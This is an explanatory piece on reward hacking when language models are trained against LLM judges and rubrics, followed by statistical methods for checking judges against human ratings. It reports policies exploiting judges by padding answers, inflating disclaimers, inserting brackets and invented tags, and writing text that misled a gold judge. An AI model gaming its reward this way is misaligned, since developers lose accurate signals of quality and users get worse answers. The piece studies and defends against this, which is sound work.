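By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's apparent gains were false credit. False credit rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a more capable policy didn't avoid the problem.

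The rate can rise even if the policy isn't gaming the judge more. If real improvements become rarer while the judge makes the same number of mistakes, those mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. A separate test suggests that quality did decline. On 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By these figures, it lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper says a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so this test also relied on a model.

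Training seems to have widened the gap between the judges. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, compared with about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B in both subjects. During training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B. The two comparisons aren't exactly alike, because the one on untrained answers counted a credit as false if only a majority of the panel rejected it.

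The remaining 15% to 28% under the strong judge is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising passes and fails. In medicine, the panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 and GPT-OSS-120B alone scored 80.2, so the panel may not always be right when it disagrees with the strong judge. The researchers still regard their rates as a lower bound, because they count a credit only if every panel member rejects it.

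### How judges give false credit

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each of the 53,447 false credits in the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations by type. Nearly all fell into three types of similar size. The refund examples in the table are illustrations.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says why the payment failed and when the shop sent it again | "We sent it again this morning." |
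| Crediting unstated content | 34.6% | Says where the refund is | "We're taking care of your refund." |
| Taking a topic match for the precise claim | 29.4% | Says that the bank returned the payment | "Bank transfers can take a few days." |

The proportions hardly changed during training or between subjects. They were also nearly the same for both judges, so the strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weaker one, but less often.

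The judge's most common error, at 32.9% of cases, was crediting a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. A developer could split such criteria in two when writing the rubric, so that the judge grades each requirement separately. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this, and more criteria give the judge more chances to make the other two kinds of error.

### Replies that meet the rubric and get worse

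A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would give no false credit, but the rubric could still reward the wrong replies. One test compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

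| Quality, judged without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The overall rating fell in all four runs, but by less with the strong judge. In medicine it fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and 1.0 with the strong one, and in science by about 1.7 and 0.3 respectively.

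The fall in relevance may partly reflect the fall in conciseness. The judges' instructions defined the middle of the relevance scale as mostly on topic "with some drift or padding", so a long answer would lose marks on both scales. Lukassen and colleagues also found that recent judges tend to penalise padding heavily. People might have minded the longer answers less, but no human rated these pairs. The drop in factual correctness is more worrying, because length alone doesn't make a medical claim false.

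The most likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. An LLM classifier sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 questions by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require an answer to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. Rubric authors can easily list what a good answer should mention, but would struggle to list every way an answer could ramble or mislead.

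Rubrics that reward the presence of information favour longer replies, because an extra sentence can gain credit and rarely loses any. Suppose the shop's rubric had ten equally weighted criteria, each requiring a piece of information, and every extra sentence had a one-in-five chance of meeting another criterion. Each extra sentence would add 0.02 to the expected reward until the reply met all ten. GRPO would tend to favour the longest replies in each group, even if the customer needed only two sentences.

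The medical policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. They met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, with the largest rise among safety disclaimers (from 25.6% to 60.4%). They met 49.6% of the other criteria, down from 51.6%. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher, so they may have contained more errors only because they made more claims.

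These are correlations, and nobody tested them directly by training a second policy on rubrics with a different balance. Two later papers start from the same concern. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in a rubric before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) questions the weighted sum itself, because it lets a reply make up for a serious fault by earning points elsewhere.

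### Judges that reason before giving a mark

A judge that writes out its reasoning might be harder to game. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned judges that do this and judges that don't, using marks from a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which also supplied the gold score. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

With judges that gave a mark immediately, most policies eventually got the maximum of 9 from their own judge, but their gold scores had fallen by then. Larger judges delayed the fall and led to higher peak gold scores, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented it. The table compares four of the judges, and its agreement figures show how closely each matched the gold judge on a fixed set of replies, with 100 being perfect.

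| Judge | Agreement | Result of training, according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate mark | 87.8 | severe reward hacking |
| 14B, immediate mark, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, then refined | 89.3 | score kept rising |

With rubrics written by the gold judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge was slightly more accurate than the best reasoning judge but still much easier to game. A detailed rubric can therefore make a judge more accurate on existing replies without making it safe to train against.

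Judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning before each mark led to more reward hacking than those that wrote 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results. However, the successful judges had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so a policy that scored well with one was likely to score well with the other. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the highest scores came from text that misled the gold judge, despite instructions meant to prevent this. The text also misled GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark. The rising gold score in the last row of the table is therefore not evidence of better replies.

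This result also casts some doubt on the flat exploitation rates with the strong judge in the medical and science experiments, because that judge was GPT-OSS-120B too. The medical runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments the gold score began to climb steeply only after 700 to 1,000. The set-ups differ, so the steps aren't directly comparable, but a judge that resists exploitation in a short run may still be exploited in a longer one.

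### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward less predictable by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step. All replies in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

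The argument for it concerns noise. Let f be the share of criteria dropped, and take a reply's lead over its group before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Dropout shrinks every lead to 1 − f of its size on average, which the division then cancels. It also adds a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where δ is the difference between the reply's mark on a criterion and the group's average mark. Suppose two replies each lead by 5 points and f is 0.5. One owes its lead to a single criterion of weight 5, and the other to five criteria of weight 1. If every δ is about 1, both keep an average lead of 2.5, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the single-criterion reply and only 1.1 for the other. A noisier signal slows learning, so the policy should pick up one-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition rather than an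 established mechanism.

Policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, provided the gold score on separate benchmarks. The table shows the largest policy's gold scores, in percent.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
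|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The smaller policies gained between 0 and 5.3 points in the later steps. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria made the result half a point worse than no dropout, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria on which replies differed most did worse still, by 1.2 points.

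Many rubrics state the same requirement several times in different words, so a trick can still earn reward when dropout removes only one version. Dropping similar criteria together added a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all these results come from single runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

A more serious qualification is that dropout mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training. A developer who kept the best version from each run would gain only 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science from dropout. The science policy trained without dropout was about 10 points better at its peak than the dropout policy was in the later steps.

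Dropout also suits long rubrics better than short ones. Yang and colleagues' rubrics had nearly 30 criteria on average, while the shop's has four. Without the location criterion, the polite reply that never says where the refund is would score 5/5, and the blunt reply that does say would score 3/5. If dropout removed one of the four criteria at random at each step, this would happen on a quarter of the steps. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropout, but they didn't try it.

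### Stopping in time

Stopping at the peak requires a way to detect it, and asking a panel of frontier models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, have the policy write ten answers to each test question, and calculate the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. When it stops shrinking, training has probably stopped helping.

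In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing a version of the policy by this signal gave a panel reward within 0.13 percentage points of the best for all three policy sizes. Choosing by the training judge's score led to versions from the end of the run, which were 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. But the signal shows only whether the policy has absorbed the rubric. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end of the run, although the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

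In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained medical model a reward of 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt. Without the rubric in the prompt, the policy trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38. This result may matter more to the shop because its four criteria apply to every complaint, whereas question-specific rubrics aren't available when real users ask questions. The shop could put its criteria in the prompt and see how much is left for training to improve.

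### Gradient regularisation and the KL penalty

Other safeguards leave the reward alone and change how the policy learns from it. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often means finding a sharp peak, where a small change to a reply causes a large jump in its score. If true quality varies smoothly between similar replies, such a jump must be an error in the reward. Their method, *gradient regularisation*, steers training away from sharp peaks by maximising

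$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

The gradient ∇J measures how quickly the average reward changes as the policy's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method adds little to training time. In one set-up, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

To compare it with a KL penalty, the researchers trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came either from exact rules or from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer. The table gives the share of test problems solved, which a program can check without relying on a model's judgment.

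| Safeguard | Rules, 0.5B policy | Rules, 1.5B policy | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a safeguard, the larger policy learned to fool the judge with brackets and invented tags, and almost stopped solving problems. Gradient regularisation prevented this collapse and did better than the KL penalty on every reported result.

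The evidence for open-ended replies is weaker. On a set of general requests, the 3-billion-parameter policy's replies beat reference replies 44.2% of the time with no safeguard, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation. For the smallest policy, the figures were 12.8%, 16.9% and 18.5%. GPT-4.1-Nano judged these comparisons and also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model. The policy may therefore have learned GPT-4.1-Nano's biases, which would raise its win rate in this test.

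The KL penalty looks more useful here than in the experiments by Liu and colleagues or those by Gao and colleagues, where it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. One possible explanation is that the penalty slows the policy down enough for a run of fixed length to end before the collapse. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small KL penalty in all four of their main runs, and exploitation still rose with the weak judge.

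Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour a reward's mistakes if those mistakes are spread evenly over many similar replies. A preference for length or warmth could be such a mistake, because the score would rise gradually with each added sentence or kind word. The method also assumes that similar replies have similar quality, which is not always true. Changing "3 March" to "13 March" in a refund reply adds one character and makes the reply false.

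### Negative criteria and criteria that change

If rubrics give too much credit for what a response includes, an obvious remedy is to add *negative criteria*, which subtract credit for faults such as padding, unsupported claims or self-praise. RIFL, a system from Yang and colleagues, adds a fixed set of these for known failures, though they point out that somebody has to write them. Mahmoud and colleagues name targeted negative criteria as a next step, but they trained only with positively weighted criteria. Neither paper measures how much such penalties help.

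Rubric penalties seem limited in how well they can prevent gaming. A yes-or-no criterion applies its penalty only once, however often the fault occurs. In the shop's rubric, one unrelated promotion lowers the reward by 0.1, and four more don't lower it any further. The penalty also has to be larger than the reward the fault earns on other criteria. If padding a reply lets it meet one more criterion of weight 2, a penalty of 1 for padding still leaves the padded reply with a higher reward.

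A fixed list of penalties covers only the faults its author expected, but criteria that change during training can adapt as the policy finds new ones. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to find the weakest point in each reply. For a biography, the critic picks one claim it expects to be false, and an external tool checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic earns the reward if the claim is false, and the policy earns it if the claim is true. Both models keep learning, so the policy can't rely on a fixed set of checks.

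The researchers trained on 120 biography subjects and tested on 50 others. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Training method | Share of claims that were correct | Claims checked in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | none |
| Reward model | 72.3% | none |
| Checking every claim | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic picks one claim per check | 88.9% | 76,800 |

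The critic's main advantage is that it needs fewer checks. It slightly outperformed checking every claim while using less than a fifth as many. The reward model was less reliable. In four-sentence biographies, training against it lowered the share of correct claims from 69.6% to 65.4%. FactScore both checked claims during training and measured the results, so the test wouldn't reveal whether a policy had learned to exploit FactScore's errors.

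A shop could use the same design for facts it can check against the order record. For tone, the checker would have to be a person or another judge, and the policy could learn to exploit that judge too.

### Several reward models, and exact rules as gates

A *reward-model ensemble* scores each reply with several separately trained reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. A reply then gains less if one model overrates it by accident. Yang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles help against overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Both studies concern trained reward models rather than rubric judges, and each extra model adds to the cost of training.

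Neither an ensemble nor a panel of judges can correct a mistake that all its members share, such as a preference for length learned from the same raters. The weak and strong judges in the medical and science runs made the same kinds of error, though perhaps not on the same answers.

An exact rule can also act as a *gate*, so that a reply that fails the rule gets a reward of zero and one that passes gets the judge's score. The shop might require each reply to have at most 60 words and a correct case number. None of these experiments tested gates for tone or relevance. The nearest evidence is in the mathematics table above, where the unprotected 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 72.9% of problems when rules supplied the reward and 1.9% when a judge did. But those rules replaced the judge, whereas with a gate the judge would still score every reply that passes.

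Adding a rule's points to the rest of the reward can also encourage gaming. In the mathematics runs, Ackermann and colleagues added points for correct formatting to those for a correct answer. Without a safeguard, the smaller policy concentrated on formatting and solved fewer problems than it could have. A gate would remove this incentive, because correct formatting would earn nothing by itself. But if the starting policy almost never passes the gate, every reply in a group scores zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from, so the shop might have to start with a 150-word limit and tighten it gradually.

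A word limit would at least address the growth in length. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, every science answer late in training without dropout ran to the maximum length the software allowed. With a 60-word limit, the policy couldn't earn credit by mentioning everything in a refund reply, so it would have to meet some criteria and leave out others. But training would still favor whatever the judge rewards, and that could include a short phrase such as "We're taking care of your refund."

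## How is a score checked against human ratings?

A developer who wants to know whether a judge gives credit for "We're taking care of your refund" needs people to rate a sample of replies without seeing the judge's scores. Their ratings show how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, and the developer can use them to correct the judge's figures.

### Collecting the ratings

The first step is to choose a question that raters can answer. "Is this a good reply?" makes each rater decide how much tone and content should count. The shop could ask two questions instead: "Does the reply say where the refund is?", answered yes or no, and "How well does the tone suit this customer's message?", answered on a scale from 1 to 5. A rater who has just been annoyed by a reply's tone may also mark down its content, so different people should answer the two questions, or the same people should answer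 them in separate sessions.

The shop then has to check its judge on each question separately. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) tested six language models as possible replacements for human raters. On model-written summaries, most were good enough at rating relevance and coherence but not consistency or fluency. On replies offering emotional support to queer young people, all six rated sensitivity well but failed on four of the other nine qualities.

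Customers are the best raters of tone, because only they know whether an apology sounded sincere. Trained staff are better at rating relevance, since they can check the order record. Calderon and colleagues recommend experts wherever possible, because their test treats the raters' collective view as the right answer. They also want at least three raters. If only two people rate a reply and they disagree, there is no way to tell which of them is unusual.

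Raters should work alone, without knowing which policy wrote a reply, what score the judge gave it or what other raters thought of it. Each rater should see the replies in a different random order.

A rating given straight away measures whether the customer liked the reply, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. It may take longer to learn whether the reply was useful. A customer who reads "We sent it again this morning" can't yet know if that is true. The shop could ask for a rating on the day, then check a week later whether the refund arrived and whether the customer had to write again. Some customers write again because their bank is slow, whatever the shop told them, so to compare two policies fairly, the shop would have to assign customers to them at random.

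### What the agreement figures mean

Suppose people rate 200 replies as relevant or not, with the majority deciding each case, and the judge rates the same replies.

| | Judge: relevant | Judge: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: relevant | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| People: not relevant | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people on 150 of the 200 replies, or 75%. That sounds respectable, but a program that called every reply irrelevant would agree on 70%. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

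$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the human raters and the judge each assigned labels at random while keeping their own proportions. The raters call 30% of the replies relevant and the judge calls 45% relevant, so p_e is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.55, or 0.52. With p_o at 0.75, kappa is (0.75 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.48, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

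Only 50 of the judge's 90 "relevant" labels, or 56%, are right, which neither figure shows. Kappa treats the 40 replies that the judge wrongly accepted the same as the 10 it wrongly rejected, although a policy can learn to write more replies like the 40. Kappa also depends on how common good replies are. If only 5% of the replies were relevant and the judge made each type of mistake at the same rate as before, kappa would fall to 0.16. The judge would be no worse, so comparing kappas from different sets of replies can mislead.

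*Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters, even if each has rated only some of the replies. It compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the table, D_o is 0.25. Two labels drawn at random from all 400 would differ 47% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.47, or 0.47. For marks on a scale, alpha can use the squared distance between them, so a 1 against a 5 counts as 16 times as much disagreement as a 4 against a 5. Basic Cohen's kappa counts both mismatches equally.

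Kappa and alpha can be low even when raters agree on most items, if nearly all the labels are the same. Suppose two people each reject 5 of 100 replies as not calm, and they pick different ones. They agree on 90% of the replies, but kappa and alpha are both about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The low figure reflects that the raters have shown no shared ability to spot a reply that isn't calm, but it doesn't mean they disagree about most replies.

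When raters choose between two replies, the usual measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same reply as the raters. The highest achievable accuracy may be well below 100%. If 80% of people prefer the same reply in each pair, a judge that always picks the popular reply will match a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will match each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A pairwise accuracy of 75% would therefore be close to the best possible on those pairs, but poor on pairs where everyone agrees. The result also depends on which models wrote the replies. A judge may easily tell a strong model's reply from a weak one's and still be unable to rank eight similar replies from one policy, which is what GRPO requires.

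Kendall's tau, a *rank correlation*, is the share of pairs of replies that the model and the human raters put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It ignores how high the scores are, so a judge that scores every reply two points too high can still get a perfect tau of 1.

A worse problem is that pooling replies to different messages can hide a judge's mistakes in ranking replies to the same message. Suppose people give two replies to an easy message 8 and 9, and two replies to a hard message 2 and 3. The judge gives the first pair 9 and 8, and the second pair 3 and 2. Spearman's correlation, which compares the positions in the two rankings, is 0.6 over the four replies, because the judge also scores the replies to the easy message higher. Yet the judge has reversed the order within each message, so GRPO would favour the worse reply every time. To avoid this,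 a developer can calculate the correlation for each message separately and average the results.

### Correcting a judged rate

The table also gives the judge's error rates, which can correct its verdicts on other replies. The judge accepted 50 of the 60 relevant replies, so its *sensitivity*, s, is 83%. It accepted 40 of the 140 irrelevant ones, so its false-positive rate, f, is 29%. If the true share of relevant replies is θ, the judge will accept a share p made up of both kinds:

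$$p = \theta s + (1 - \theta) f \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the judge accepts 60% of a new batch of replies, the corrected share of relevant replies is (0.60 − 0.286)/(0.833 − 0.286), or about 57%. The raw figure is close here because the judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections almost cancel. They don't cancel in the original 200 replies, where the judge accepts 45% and people accept 30%. With these error rates, the judge's figure is too high when fewer than 63% of the replies are relevant and too low when more are.

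Suppose that training has taught the policy to write irrelevant replies that the judge marks as relevant, and the false-positive rate has doubled to 57%. If the judge now marks 60% of replies as relevant, only (0.60 − 0.571)/(0.833 − 0.571), or about 11%, actually are. The shop would have seen the judged rate rise from 45% to 60% during training while the true rate fell from 30% to 11%. If it had corrected the judged rate using the old error rates, it would have reported that relevance rose to 57%.

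The corrected figure is also uncertain, because it relies on error rates estimated from a limited number of human ratings. Lee and colleagues give its approximate standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

The judge has marked n new replies, and people have already rated m₀ replies as bad and m₁ as good. With n = 2,000 and m₀ + m₁ = 200, the 95% interval around 57% runs from about 45% to 70%. Having the judge mark more replies would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human ratings. If people had rated 200 fresh replies and found the doubled false-positive rate, the interval around 11% would run from 0% to about 40%. This interval is wider because the estimate is divided by s − f, known as Youden's J, which has fallen from 0.55 to 0.26, and a smaller divisor magnifies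 every error.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' replies. It reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they examined. Their 95% intervals, which include further small-sample adjustments, contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But they split each model's replies at random into one set for measuring the judge's errors and another for testing the correction, so the judge's error rates were the same in both.

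### Why a trained policy needs fresh ratings

Error rates measured on one set of replies apply to another only if the judge makes each type of mistake equally often on both. Lee and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption when the judge and its prompt stay the same. Training a model to score well with the judge breaks the assumption, because it rewards replies that the judge overrates.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a judge's error rates from one model's answers on another's can be badly misleading. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions with known correct answers. Youden's J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

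| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True accuracy | 4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (interval from −64 to 53) |

Correcting the raw result with shared error rates made it worse. The corrected 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, which wrongly excluded any lead for Gemma. Using separate error rates avoided this error, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

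Fiedler compared two different models, not one model before and after training, and neither had been trained against the judge. The shift during training could be smaller, because the policy starts from the same model, or larger, because training favors replies the judge overrates. A developer can only find out by having people rate the trained policy's replies. These should be a random sample from the version being tested, and each later version needs new ratings if the developer wants to report its quality.

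### Prediction-powered inference

Once people are rating fresh replies, *prediction-powered inference* is a simpler way to correct the judge's average score. It uses a small number of human ratings to measure how far that average is off, then adjusts the average over a much larger set of replies.

Suppose the trained policy writes 10,000 replies and the judge accepts 60% of them. People rate 200 of these, chosen at random. On those 200, the judge accepts 62% and people accept 25%, so the judge is 37 points too high. Subtracting 37 points from the judge's 60% gives an estimate of 23%. In general,

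$$\hat\theta = \bar{J}_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar{H}_{\text{rated}} - \bar{J}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

where J̄ is the judge's average and H̄ is the average of the human ratings. The same arithmetic works for marks from 1 to 5. It doesn't matter why the judge is wrong, so long as the replies that people rate are a fair sample of the whole batch.

With a poor judge, this estimate can be less precise than the human ratings alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge less weight when its marks are less informative:

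$$\hat\theta = \bar{H}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar{J}_{\text{all}} - \bar{J}_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value comes from the data and is about 0.46 for the judge in the 200-reply table. The table below shows the resulting margins of error, assuming the judge has marked a very large number of replies and 30% are truly relevant.

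| Method, with 200 human ratings | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | ±6.4 |
| Error-rate correction | ±10.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±6.6 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.46 | ±5.5 |

With PPI++, the 200 human ratings are as informative as about 268 would be without a judge. The gain depends on the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the human ratings, which is only 0.25 here. If the correlation itself were 0.9, the same 200 ratings would be as informative as more than 1,000 without a judge.

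Published gains are also moderate. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports that on one set of tasks, earlier methods of this kind narrowed the interval to 91% or 93% of the width obtained from human ratings alone, and its own method narrowed it to 85%. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), which ranked models on three question-answering benchmarks with 5% of the items labelled, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 89% to 95% of the time. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell below the interval.

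One advantage of the error-rate correction is that it can reuse old ratings when only the share of good replies has changed. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference would be biased in that case. But if training may have changed the judge's error rates, neither method can safely use the old ratings.

Lee and colleagues also ask whether it would be better to have people rate the new replies directly. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad replies, then by their formula the error-rate correction is the better choice only when that accuracy is above about 85%, and only for true rates near the middle of the range. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. A shop that has a mediocre judge and can collect 200 ratings should have people rate the new policy's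 replies and use the judge, if at all, through PPI++.

### The alternative annotator test

Estimating an average doesn't show whether a judge could take a human rater's place on individual replies. Calderon and colleagues designed the *alternative annotator test* to decide this. It asks whether the judge represents the other raters as well as one of their own group does:

1. Set one rater aside. For each reply, count how many of the remaining raters gave the same mark as the judge, and how many gave the same mark as the rater who was set aside. If that rater gave a 2, the judge a 4 and the other two raters both a 4, the judge wins on this reply. When the marks are continuous, the test compares distances instead of exact matches.
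2. Calculate the share of replies on which the judge did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for untrained ones.
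4. Repeat this with each rater set aside in turn, using a stricter threshold for significance because there are several tests.
5. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose that on 100 replies a trained rater does better than the judge on 20, the judge does better on 15, and they tie on 65. The judge then does at least as well as the rater on 80% of replies, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 85%. The 5-point gap is within the allowance of 15, but with 100 replies the p-value is about 0.047, which isn't low enough after the adjustment for testing three raters. With 200 replies and the same percentages, the p-value falls to about 0.009, which is low enough for the judge to win against this rater.

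Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 replies in most cases and at least 30. With an allowance of 0.1, their judges usually needed 100 to 150 replies. Almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. A developer should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results.

A pass can also be misleading when most of the human ratings are the same. In the summaries dataset, people gave 89% of the summaries the top mark for consistency. Mistral 7B passed on consistency because it also gave almost everything the top mark, while better judges failed. A judge that calls every refund reply calm could likewise pass if most of the replies were calm. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare marks more weight.

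The test requires each rater to rate a good number of replies, which customers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each reply, regardless of who gave them, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and calculates alpha again. The judge may increase the disagreement, 1 − α, by up to 10%. If people's alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha with the judge included must stay above 0.34. The procedure repeats this on hundreds of random resamples of the replies, and the judge passes only if it stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

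In simulations with known right answers, this test accepted 88% of the judges that were better than the human raters when it used 100 items, and 98% when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the judges that were worse. On 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, recent judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). Letting each judge use its best prompt raised this to 47%, but some of that gain may be luck, because each judge had several attempts at the same data. No judge passed on a dataset about persuasiveness or on one about loneliness. People agreed closely with one another on loneliness (alpha = 0.90), so the task was clear to them even though the judges failed at it.

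### When raters disagree

Averages and majority votes hide disagreement. Suppose one refund reply gets a 3 for tone from every rater, and another gets a 1 from half of them and a 5 from the rest. Both average 3, but the first reply is mediocre, while the second suits some customers very well and annoys others, perhaps because some want a brisk answer and others want sympathy. A judge trained on the averages would treat the two replies as equally good, and the shop would miss the chance to choose a tone for each customer.

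When raters disagree about whether a reply says where the refund is, the likely causes are careless raters or an unclear question, since people's tastes shouldn't affect the answer. Raters might not know, for example, whether "your bank has it" counts as a location. The shop can separate taste from carelessness by giving each rater a few replies twice, some days apart. If raters give the same marks both times but differ from others, they probably have different tastes. Raters who contradict themselves are guessing or don't understand the question.

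A minority of raters may also notice something the majority misses. Calderon and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where often only one rater, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises that a text is offensive. If one rater marks a reply down for sounding condescending, that mark is worth reviewing before a majority vote discards it.

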